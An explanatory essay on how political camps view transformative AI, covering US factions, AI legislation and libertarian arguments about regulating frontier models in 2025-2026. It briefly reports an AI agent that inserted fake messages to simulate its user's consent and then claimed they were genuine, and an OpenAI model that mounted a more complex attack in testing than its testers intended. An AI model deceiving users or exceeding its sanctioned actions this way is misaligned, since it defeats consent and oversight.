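# How Political Ideologies View Transformative AI

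## The questions that divide the camps

Political ideologies are sets of beliefs about how people should live together, including how far to trust the state, what markets do well, whether economies should keep growing and what human beings are like. These beliefs shape how people judge artificial intelligence (AI). Libertarians, accelerationists, conservatives, liberals, socialists and advocates of degrowth (a planned, democratic reduction of production and consumption) therefore disagree about how fast to build advanced AI, who should control it and whether to build it at all. In *The AI safety debate is confusing*, McQue (2026) told the audience of the American broadcaster NPR that these groups do not divide into supporters and opponents.

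### Terms

Transformative AI is AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The term goes back to Karnofsky's 2016 post *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Karnofsky wanted a more inclusive term than "superintelligence", since a system might transform the economy while still being worse than people at some things.

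Superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best humans in virtually every intellectual task. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, sets a lower bar. It would ban any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, any system that someone could easily modify to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

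Existential risk here means the risk that AI escapes human control and causes human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic misuse is very large harm that people do with AI, such as a cyberattack on hospitals or a bioweapon. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 treats the two separately. According to IISD's summary, *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, the report makes malicious use its own category and places loss of control under malfunctions. California's frontier AI law of 2025 covers both as catastrophic risks. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) says these include a model evading its developer's control and a model giving expert help with biological or nuclear weapons. A legislator who considers loss of control unrealistic can still support such a law because it also addresses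 weapons.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Lawmakers have usually used the number of arithmetic operations in a model's training as a proxy for its capability. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives two such thresholds, 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in a Biden-era American export rule. But the number of operations is a poor proxy. In December 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took this as bad news for any international agreement that relies on monitoring computing power.

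### Ideology, party and faction

An ideology is a set of premises. A party is an organisation that runs candidates for office. A faction, as used here, is a group of people who act together on one issue, whatever else they believe.

A fight in the US Senate in 2025 shows how factions can differ from ideologies. A Republican budget bill contained a moratorium on state AI laws, a form of preemption (a federal law that overrides or forbids state laws on the same matter). In July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to American AI politics, lists among the moratorium's opponents Sanders and Senator Elizabeth Warren on the left, and Senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene and the broadcaster Steve Bannon on the right. Sanders calls himself a democratic socialist, Paul is a libertarian who distrusts nearly all federal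 power, and Hawley is a conservative who wants government to rein in the big technology firms. They formed one faction on this issue though they share no ideology, and Hawley and Paul were opposing a provision in their own party's bill.

Observers have disagreed about whether AI divides American politics along party lines or across them. In March 2026 Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, argued that President Trump had clarified the alignments with a December 2025 executive order against state regulation, which put him on the industry's side. By August the alignments looked less clear. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) described a group called Humans First that claims to speak for Trump's base, though people close to the administration denied that it had any influence in the White House. The same article reported that Casar,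 who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, was looking for common ground with libertarian Republicans on surveillance. Both accounts can be right, because the order made the president's position plain and so showed how many of his supporters did not share it. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a split between technology-minded libertarians and nationalist populists in Trump's coalition, and The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* identifies three camps on the right.

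### Five questions

Five questions underlie the factions' disagreements: whether the danger is real, which danger comes first, whom to trust with power over AI, whether growth is good, and who should own the gains.

People who doubt the danger have incompatible reasons. Some think AI is much less capable than its makers claim. Others think it is advancing very fast and will mostly do good. An essay called *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* sorts the disputants into Doomers, Realists and Boosters, and notes that on almost every important issue two of the groups side against the third. Doomers and Boosters both expect rapid progress. Realists and Boosters agree that extinction should not be a big worry at present. Doomers and Realists both accuse Boosters of playing down serious risks. So a campaigner who hears "I don't believe in existential risk" still knows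 fairly little about the speaker's other views on AI.

People who accept that AI is dangerous disagree about which dangers to address first. Some put loss of control first, while others prioritize bioweapons, mass unemployment, surveillance, discrimination or harm to children, and they use the same vocabulary for all of these. "Safety", in Gage's glossary, means preventing extinction to one faction, preventing bias to another and protecting children to the populist right. To the technology right (the investors, founders and officials who want AI built fast with few rules), it means disguised regulatory capture, in which rules serve the firms they were meant to restrain. The order matters because the dangers need different remedies, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another. A treaty against superintelligence, for example, does not help a tenant whom a biased screening program has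 turned down.

Who should hold power over the technology is perhaps the most purely political of the five questions. Sanders and Casar trust the state. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that a new federal department would have to approve advanced systems before anyone deployed them, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Others would start with the firms. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that each laboratory adopt common limits and not cross one until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. The limits would rest partly on "loss", a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's own figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A third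 answer is the market, where no single body decides, and a fourth is the communities that live with the results. Each answer looks dangerous to someone else. A libertarian sees a federal AI department as the concentration of power that makes AI frightening, and a socialist sees a laboratory that polices itself the same way.

People who agree on the previous questions may still disagree about growth. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 manifesto that "everything good is downstream of growth". Degrowth advocates believe rich countries already produce too much, so they would consider an AI that sped up production a failure even if it never disobeyed anyone. Many people who fear superintelligence would still welcome the growth that a controllable AI might bring.

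The camps also disagree about who will receive the proceeds of AI. Andreessen says markets spread them, including to people the innovators will never meet. Socialists reply that whoever owns the machines will keep most of the earnings. Both sides use the slogan "democratize AI". According to Gage, Andreessen's firm uses it to mean deregulated open-source software, while left-wing populists use it to mean public ownership and access.

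Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* gives another list of questions: what a mind is, how knowledge grows, how societies should act under uncertainty, whether intelligence brings good values with it, and whether markets can absorb technological shocks. Most of these come earlier in the chain of reasoning and help explain why someone finds the danger credible, but two people could answer all five alike and still disagree about who should own a data centre.

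### Where the AI safety movement fits

The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, donors and campaigners who want advanced AI slowed, tested or regulated because of catastrophic or existential risk. It has firm views on whether the danger is real and which danger comes first, but no common position on growth and ownership, which is the main reason not to count it as a party ideology. Gage describes its largest political network, Public First, as backing Democrats through one committee and Republicans through another. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, lead the network.

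Its members also disagree on whom to trust. Purists around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, want development shut down, while Anthropic, which shares much of their worry, builds frontier models. Cappelletti reported that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the Sanders-Casar ban. In the same month, Mike Rogers, a Republican Senate nominee and Trump ally, said a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had convinced him of the need to slow down.

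Critics are right that the movement has philosophical roots. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen traces much of its funding and leadership to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Some effective altruist thinkers reasoned that extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all future flourishing, and by 2019 they ranked rogue AI as the most pressing existential threat of the century. Giving moral weight to future flourishing is a substantive premise that a person can reject. But it does not determine how its holders should vote on taxes, and people can fear extinction within a few years without accepting it.

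### Two maps of the debate

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three "sociotechnical imaginaries" of AI risk. The term comes from the scholar Sheila Jasanoff and means, roughly, a shared and publicly performed vision of a desirable future that science and technology are supposed to bring about. The paper uses one manifesto-like text for each camp. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) represents the camp focused on existential risk. Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) represents accelerationism, the view that technological development should go faster because growth solves more problems than it causes. The 2022 research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents the critical scholars who put present harms first. Oldenburg and Papyshev read each text for four things.

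| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Catastrophe, unless governments halt or strictly limit superintelligence | Abundance through ever faster growth | Technology that communities shape together and may refuse |
| Social order and values | Survival first; if AI is misaligned, all humanity loses | Builders and entrepreneurs lead; ambition and risk-taking | Power and resources move to marginalised people; care and solidarity |
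| Science and technology | Capable of great progress and of extinction | The answer to every material problem | A political tool that should follow community needs |
| Who can change the course | States acting together, and soon | Entrepreneurs in free markets | Organised communities, from below |

Their main conclusion, about the last row, is that all three texts treat the future as fixed unless the reader adopts the author's remedy, and that this narrows the policies governments consider. They prefer a pragmatic approach that starts from observed harms and revises rules by experiment.

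Oldenburg and Papyshev's comparison of values is convincing, but their charge of determinism is less so. "If we build this, we will probably die, so let us not build it" is a conditional warning, as is nearly every argument for changing course. They find determinism even in DAIR, whose text insists that people can refuse a technology, and a category that includes DAIR would exclude few political programmes. They also concede that catastrophic risks are a problem for their own remedy, because a government cannot learn by trial and error from a disaster that leaves no second chance.

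Oldenburg and Papyshev relied on one text per camp, which is thin evidence, and they call the result a snapshot. They sorted the camps by attitude to risk and left political views to later research, so religious conservatives, trade unions and degrowth do not appear as separate camps. A larger sample does not by itself bring political views in. The forum post *AI discourse analyzed* used 400,000 tweets from about 740 prominent accounts, had an AI model summarise each account's views, and identified five groups with names such as "Frontier Capability Maximizers" and "Paradigm Skeptics". Those labels also describe opinions about the technology and don't cover views on property, family or nation.

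Gage's guide starts from organisations and money. It divides American AI politics into six factions:

- the Tech Right, which expects abundance and wants one federal law in place of state rules;
- AI Safety, which wants binding rules for frontier laboratories;
- AI Ethics, which concentrates on bias and discrimination;
- AI Populists, on the left, who object to the people who control AI more than to the technology;
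- MAGA Populists, from Trump's base, who distrust Big Tech and have turned against data centres;
- Pragmatists, who work on the text of bills and stay out of campaigns.

This map includes much that the academic one misses, especially the two populist factions and their alliance against data centres. But it has no libertarian faction, although Paul helped defeat the moratorium and the Tech Right borrows many libertarian arguments. It also groups socialists into a broader populist left, omits degrowth, and covers only the United States.

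The guide also comes from a participant. Gage directs the Higher Ground Institute, a nonprofit that the progressive venture fund Higher Ground Labs helped launch, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Progressive Incubator Looks to 'De-Risk' New Tech for Campaigns*. The institute describes its work as helping progressive organisations use new technology, and Higher Ground Labs said in a launch email that it would help propel Democratic groups forward. Readers can check the guide's spending figures against public filings, but its framing calls for more care. Gage writes that only the AI Populists are defined by their answer to "who has power?", while every other faction is defined by its answer to "what is AI?" This flatters the camp closest to the institute's own. But the Tech Right's complaint that regulation entrenches the leading firms also concerns who has power.

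### The American dispute in 2026

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the US government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare (October 2026), in "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing ...", judged that the government's dealings with the laboratories had amounted to licensing in practice. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the government to back an international effort on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Company leaders also called for a slowdown in September. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) counted the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google among those who wanted to slow the race. Trump dismissed the warnings, and his former AI adviser David Sacks told the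 laboratories to slow themselves down if they meant it. Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent but not on what to do, and Basu thought consensus on federal regulation unlikely before 2029. The November midterms were the first general election in which AI money was a significant force, with $72.3 million from AI-focused political committees by Gage's count.

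## The libertarian case against regulating AI

Libertarians believe that people should be free to do as they like with their own lives and property, and that government should use force mainly to stop violence, theft and fraud. They argue that government knows too little to regulate AI well, that firms capture their regulators, that government keeps the powers it takes in a crisis, that existing law is good enough, and that delaying AI does harm. In the United States, these arguments come mainly from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, from the magazine Reason, and from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

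### Regulators cannot know enough in advance

In his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society", the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is local and fleeting. A shipper knows which steamer will sail half empty, but no ministry could collect every such fact in time to use it, a difficulty known as the knowledge problem. Prices let people adjust to such facts without knowing them. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it even if they never hear the reason.

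Thierer applies the same idea to technology. Under permissionless innovation, the law allows new technologies by default and deals with harms after they appear. Thierer makes an exception for "a concrete, near-term threat", according to the Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI*, excerpted by the R Street Institute. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes the government's role under this rule as enforcing existing laws and helping industry set voluntary standards.

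Winter and Bullock reject Thierer's conclusion but supply some of the best evidence for the premise behind it. Congress tried to regulate home taping with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, but the personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost immediately. Washington's hands-off treatment of the early internet looks better in hindsight. Frazier (2026) writes in *The AI Future* that AI companies revise their tools faster than any committee can follow, and recommends pilot programmes and laws with expiry dates. Dean Ball, a former adviser in Trump's White House, worries more that early rules would lock in a mistake. In Wiblin's summary of the argument, they might target rogue AI when the real problem is concentrated power. Ball would still allow some rules against catastrophic risks.

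Libertarians disagree about what the knowledge problem implies for federalism. Thierer (2025), in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, asked Congress to pause AI regulation, and the moratorium that the Senate removed in July 2025 rested on similar reasoning. The opposing argument is that if nobody knows the right rule, fifty states trying different ones may learn more than one Congress. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* takes roughly this side, crediting decentralisation rather than national uniformity with reviving American broadcasting. Supporters of preemption answer that experiments by states hinder experiments by firms, and the Washington Examiner article calls overlapping state rules "a tax on experimentation".

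A deeper objection is that Hayek's argument assumes the knowledge exists somewhere, scattered among people who will act on it. With frontier models, it may not exist at all, and then prices cannot pool it. Mangu-Ward (2024), the editor of Reason, said she did not know whether AI would shorten the working week or destroy everyone, and was sure that no one else knew either. Libertarians reply that ignorance is a reason for more experiments, since people find things out by experimenting, and this is a good reply where people can survive the failures.

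### Large firms capture the rules

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Regulation can favor large companies because a legal department that costs $5 million a year is a small expense for a company with billions in revenue but more than a start-up can afford. Companies can also influence the rules, because an agency that regulates a difficult technology has to hire from, and listen to, the companies that understand it.

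Steven Greenhut, writing in Reason in September 2026, expected California's new chatbot laws to "protect big players from competition from startups". An essay in The Daily Economy illustrates this effect with the licensing of broadcast frequencies, which left three networks in control of American television until cable arrived. The essay is not quite right that cable was outside the regulator's jurisdiction. The Federal Communications Commission restricted cable in the 1960s and relaxed the restrictions later. Because the restrictions were partly meant to protect existing broadcasters, they support the libertarian case.

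Recent AI laws exempt small companies to avoid this problem. Lawfare reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei cited California's frontier law and New York's RAISE Act as examples. A start-up that never trains a frontier model does not pay to comply with them. Libertarians can answer that the leading firms still help set the threshold for coverage, and that a successful start-up will one day cross it.

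Libertarians less often mention that the capture argument also applies to deregulation. If companies bend public decisions to their advantage, a decision not to regulate is as suspect as any other. Investors in AI have spent heavily to block state laws. AI companies, however, do not all want the same thing from government. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values" on the same day that Meta's chief scientist signed the letter asking for ways to slow it.

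### Emergency powers outlive emergencies

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the American government grew in each great crisis of the twentieth century and never shrank all the way back. Libertarians expect an AI emergency to have the same effect. An article in Reason objected to a bill that would let a federal department nationalise advanced AI if the department judged certain dangers probable enough.

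Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, extends the worry to world government. In a 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, he argued, partly in religious terms, that the Antichrist would take power by talking constantly about existential risk and promising peace and safety. The argument doesn't depend on the theology. A limit on dangerous AI fails if one country ignores it, so it needs an authority that can inspect computers and punish violators in any country. Nobody could flee from that authority or compete with it, so if it became tyrannical, the tyranny might last forever. Thiel accepts that technology brings existential risks and wants a totalitarian world state to be counted among them.

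Some people who fear AI do describe something like this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) that protection against easily made weapons of mass destruction could require much stronger preventive policing and global governance. Matthew Petti, in a September 2026 article for Reason, pointed to AI 2027, a pair of scenarios by AI safety researchers. In the happier scenario, the US government puts all American laboratories under presidential control and pressures China to accept international control of advanced computers, and a benevolent AI ends up running a world government.

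Arms control is the obvious counterexample to Thiel's argument. Governments have restricted nuclear weapons for decades through treaties and inspections without a world state, and the Daily Economy's essay itself calls that regulation successful. Thiel's defenders can reply that software is easier to hide than a uranium plant. Amodei concedes the difficulty, and Tosin Akintola reported in Reason that his plan for testing by the United States and China has no sure way to detect secret models. Thierer told Akintola that any such plan must face the "realpolitik of global technological control". A treaty on AI would therefore probably miss some violations or require intrusive inspections. But an imperfect treaty could still gain time, and Thiel's argument works only against people who insist on a perfect one.

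### Existing law already covers real harms

In the libertarian view, legislators should look for gaps in fraud, injury and property law before writing laws specifically for AI. A swindler who uses a chatbot already commits fraud, and a company that sells a dangerous product can already be sued. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, writing in the Washington Examiner, also pointed to tools that need no new statute. The National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes voluntary guidelines, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with most frontier companies to test models before release.

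Existing law does not fit some of what AI systems do. Greenhut cites a count by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, of 1,664 loss-of-control incidents in 2026. In one, an AI agent inserted fake messages to simulate its user's consent and then told the user that the messages were genuine. Fraud normally requires a person who intends to deceive, and in this case there may be no such person. Libertarians can answer that negligence and product liability do not require intent, and that judges adapted both to the motor car without a special code. This answer is persuasive for ordinary injuries, but it does not settle who pays when the damage exceeds any company's assets. On that question, libertarians who favour liability and insurance disagree with those who think current law is enough.

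### Delay costs lives and wealth

Nuclear power is the standard example of overregulation. Winter and Bullock accept that overregulating it probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because countries burned air-polluting fuels when they could have had cheap reactors. Nobody sees the people who die for lack of a technology, so regulators get little blame for their deaths.

*Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* (Londoño, 2026) applies the argument to a letter in which Bernie Sanders asked AI companies to stop development. Sanders cited viruses that Stanford researchers made with AI's help. Londoño replies that these viruses attack bacteria, including bacteria that had evolved resistance to a natural virus, and might treat infections that drugs no longer cure. Sanders also cited an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model mounted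 a more complex attack during a test than its testers intended. Londoño argues that the incident shows why defenders need the best models, so that they can find weaknesses before attackers do.

Londoño is right about the medical promise but too quick to call the virus research simply good news, because a method for designing useful viruses may also help someone design harmful ones. The point about defence holds only if the pause is limited to law-abiding companies, because attackers would then catch up. Libertarians doubt that a universal pause is possible.

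The main objection to this premise is that a cure can still arrive after a delay, but not if civilisation is destroyed first. But people who die waiting do not get the cure either. Winter and Bullock add that powerful AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, so pausing also carries a risk of catastrophe. The harm from delay is therefore a reason to keep any pause short and well targeted. How much it should count against a pause depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is, which the premise does not establish.

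### Cato and Reason in autumn 2026

On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed publicly that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. Writers at Cato and Reason replied over the next three weeks, but not all gave the same answer.

Some think the fear of AI is mistaken. Huddleston (2026), in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, argues that there are better ways to balance the risks than shutting down innovation. Schlott (2026), in *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, distrusts the sudden passion on the subject. The economist Jeffrey Miron makes a similar case from history in *Will AI Destroy the World?* He recalls that a committee of atomic scientists warned in 1946 that nuclear weapons would destroy civilisation,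 which they have not done. This is weak evidence, because any past prediction of extinction must look wrong to anyone alive to check it, and because governments did not leave nuclear weapons to the market.

Robby Soave, in Reason, also thought the fears were misguided, but he rejected the theory, endorsed by Elon Musk, that they were a "psyop", or manufactured panic. He conceded that talk of extinction might work as marketing, and he asked how Hubinger had arrived at 10%. The question is fair, because Hubinger offered the figure as a personal estimate. A number without a derivation is a weak basis for a law, but the lack of one does not mean the risk is small.

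Petti was more interested in what the fear leads people to do. Petti argues in Reason that the safety movement wants to leave AI with an "unaccountable monopoly", and that a ban on uncontrolled research would deprive the public of knowledge about AI and of tools to defend against its misuse. This argument is harder to dismiss than Huddleston's because it holds even if superintelligence is possible, but it applies to some safety policies much better than others. A licence that only a few companies can get would concentrate control of AI, whereas the California and New York laws make AI more transparent by requiring the largest developers to publish their plans for catastrophic risks.

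Akintola asked why executives who want a slowdown do not slow down their own companies, and noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The employees wrote in their letter, according to The Next Web, that no company or country will slow down alone. A company that stops loses customers to its rivals while the danger remains. Amodei also wrote in his essay that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back. A libertarian who wants companies to act voluntarily could support removing that obstacle. Akintola's objection to Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside the laboratories was stronger. Amodei based the proposal on banking, where the embedded examiners work for federal bodies, and Akintola doubted that any federal agency would stay neutral under the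 current administration.

Londoño, writing in August, took loss of control more seriously than most of these writers and wanted better test environments. Greenhut was alarmed by the reported incidents and sympathised with the push to protect children. But he doubted that legislatures which struggle to fix the motor vehicle department's computers could control "black boxes" that puzzle even their makers.

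### Two uses of state power in 2026

The fear that government will abuse power over AI had two tests during the year, and Anthropic was the target of both.

Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February the Pentagon ended its contracts with the company and labelled it a supply-chain risk, which bars federal contractors from working with it (Berry, Bennett and colleagues, 2026, *Anthropic v. Department of War*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formalised the designation on 3 March under a procurement statute that Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, calls rarely used. The Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement. The Cato Institute joined a brief calling the designation retaliation for protected speech, and quoted Hegseth's complaints about Anthropic's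 "ideological whims" as evidence of the motive. In a Cato statement, Jennifer Huddleston said the Pentagon had told a private company to change its product or face a near-blacklisting.

The courts disagreed. A federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026) reported. An appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation on 8 April. Its judges weighed one company's finances against the military's need for AI "during an active military conflict" (MLex, 2026). At the later hearing, two of the three judges doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. One of them, Neomi Rao, called the model "a fundamental black box". Greenhut had used the same fact to argue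 that officials cannot regulate AI, but here it helped to justify an official's power to exclude the model. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, criticised Hegseth's decision.

The Commerce Department acted faster. On 12 June it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, even an Anthropic employee, could have access to the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Officials had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It was unclear whether they had the authority, since the House had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote use, which suggested that existing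 law might not cover it.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, speaking for the government, said a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the model or withdraw it. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor weaknesses that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find. No outside body settled the dispute first. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not conducted a review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

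Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, so the original emergency measure lasted less than three weeks. Some government control remained, as Higgs would have expected. In June the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reported that OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework required by its June order in August, but did not publish it. Companies had to satisfy rules the public could not read. Neither case tests Thiel's claim about a world enforcer.

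A libertarian can fairly say that both episodes show what officials do with power over AI, but neither depended on an AI regulation. The Pentagon used procurement law and Commerce used export law, and both powers would have existed even if Congress had passed no AI statute. Opposing AI bills therefore does not protect a company from these powers. A libertarian who wants to reduce them would have to push to cut back procurement exclusions and export controls themselves, including their use against hostile states.

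Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the standards and process for using any power to block a model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* likewise accepts that government should be able to stop unsafe releases but calls the June system arbitrary. Some companies came to a similar view, and PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) found people in the industry "yearning for a return to Biden-style regulation".

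The June case supports better-defined powers. A published test for dangerous capabilities, a duty to show evidence and a quick appeal would have addressed most of what went wrong, while still letting officials act if Sacks was right about the weapon. The Pentagon case is less encouraging, because written limits restrain officials only if judges enforce them. Hegseth acted under a statute, and two judges still seemed ready to defer to him. The Taxpayer Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) argued in a brief in the California case that the designation ignored the plain meaning of a related statute. Congress would also have to restrict the older powers, or officials who disliked the new procedure could avoid it by issuing a letter under one of them.

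### Harm that nobody can repair

Permissionless innovation and reliance on existing law both depend on correcting mistakes after they cause harm. People try something, and if someone gets hurt, a court awards damages and everyone else learns from it. The Hugging Face incident followed this pattern, since OpenAI contained the model and defenders learned from the attack. An engineered pandemic would not, because a court could not reverse the deaths, and after human extinction there would be no courts or people left to correct the mistake.

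Winter and Bullock argue that if AI becomes comparably dangerous to nuclear weapons, some rules must apply before anyone causes harm. Hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons and face a lawsuit only after using one. They suspect that people who oppose all such rules for AI tacitly assume it will never become that powerful. This seems right about Huddleston and Miron, who doubt the danger, but less so about Thiel, who accepts the danger but fears the proposed remedies more.

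Thierer already accepts that a "concrete, near-term threat" can justify regulation, so the dispute is over whether the threat from AI is concrete and near-term. The incidents that Greenhut cites make loss of control a more concrete threat than it was, but people could repair the damage, and the incidents do not show that extinction is near. Winter and Bullock point out, however, that a government needs years to recruit experts and set up secure testing, so one that waits until the threat is undeniable may regulate in a panic, the outcome libertarians most want to avoid.

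Compensation is not enough when a harm is irreparable, but officials still face the knowledge problem of deciding which model to stop. A pause in democracies might also only give the lead to laboratories in authoritarian states. Winter and Bullock therefore want government to spend heavily on expertise and information now and to hold back most restrictions until the evidence is better. A libertarian might object to the spending and to the new agency, which could continue after it is no longer needed. Objecting on Hayek's grounds is harder, because the plan assumes that officials do not yet know enough.

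## The libertarian case for restricting AI

The libertarian rule against harming people or taking their property without consent is a reason to oppose most regulation, but it also counts against putting others in danger. If a laboratory's work has a real chance of killing its neighbours, a libertarian has to decide whether imposing that risk wrongs them even if nobody dies.

### Imposing a risk without consent

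In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the best-known academic defence of libertarianism, the philosopher Robert Nozick pictured rights as a boundary around each person. In chapter 4, he asked why people should not be free to cross one another's boundaries if they pay compensation afterwards. Part of his answer is that allowing this would make people afraid. Someone who slips, breaks an arm and collects $2,000 may feel lucky. But if a stranger announces that he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does, you will spend the month afraid. People who never get hurt will also be afraid, and nobody will compensate them for it. Money also cannot make up for some injuries, and the person responsible may not have enough to pay.

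Banning every action that puts others at risk without their consent would be intolerable too, because driving, mining and running trains all put bystanders at some risk. Nozick looked for a line between acceptable and unacceptable risks and could not find one. An obvious rule would forbid any action whose expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, exceeds a set amount. But believers in natural rights think that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so they cannot set the amount higher than a penny, and a limit that low would make almost everything illegal.

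Nozick considered three policies for a risky action: ban it, allow it and make the risk-taker compensate anyone actually harmed, or allow it and make the risk-taker compensate everyone exposed, whether or not they are harmed. Compensating only those harmed is much easier to administer. But for risks of death, Nozick thought that paying everyone exposed might be the next best thing to real compensation, since the dead cannot collect. He also suggested that the law could award damages to a victim's estate, and that people could sell this future claim to a company while they were alive. This wouldn't work for human extinction, because nobody would buy a claim that no one would be left to pay.

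Nozick thought that people who ban a risky activity sometimes owe compensation to those they stop. If the law forbids an epileptic to drive, the people it protects should compensate him for the disadvantage, since almost everyone else drives. They owe nothing to someone who wants to play Russian roulette on them, or to a manufacturer who has to give up an unusually dangerous process but can still make money in other ways. An AI company looks more like the manufacturer. Few people train frontier models, and a company barred from doing so would still have other products to sell. Nozick admitted that such comparisons depend on how one describes the activity, since Russian roulette could also be described as having fun, which most people do.

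Stricter libertarians reject this whole approach. The economist Murray Rothbard thought that once people may use force against "risky" activities, they can justify any tyranny. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, defends a version of Rothbard's view. Warren argues that you may stop a robber who is breaking into your house, but you may not stop known robbers from meeting for pizza, even though the meeting makes a robbery more likely. Warren's test is whether someone has begun an act of aggression, and a company training a model has not attacked anyone.

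But Warren concedes in a footnote that this test does not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous science experiments. Training a frontier model is much more like a dangerous experiment than a pizza party. Warren also notes that some natural-rights theorists make an exception for imminent catastrophe. Warren thinks killing a mad scientist to save the world would be acceptable. So even a strict libertarian may be able to accept limits on AI if the danger is serious and close enough.

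### Firms that cannot pay

Economists would call the danger an externality, a harm that an activity imposes on people who did not agree to it and are not compensated. Many libertarians prefer liability to regulation because a firm that must pay for the damage it causes has a reason to prevent it. This works only if the firm has enough money. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that those who cannot pay in full for the harm they might cause have too little incentive to prevent it.

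In Shavell's model, a firm spends x on care. Spending more lowers p(x), the probability of an accident that would do harm L. Society does best when the firm minimises x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But a firm with assets y can lose no more than y, so if it is indifferent to risk, it will minimise x + p(x)y instead. When y is smaller than L, the firm spends too little on care. It may also enter a business that does more harm than good. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars in damage.

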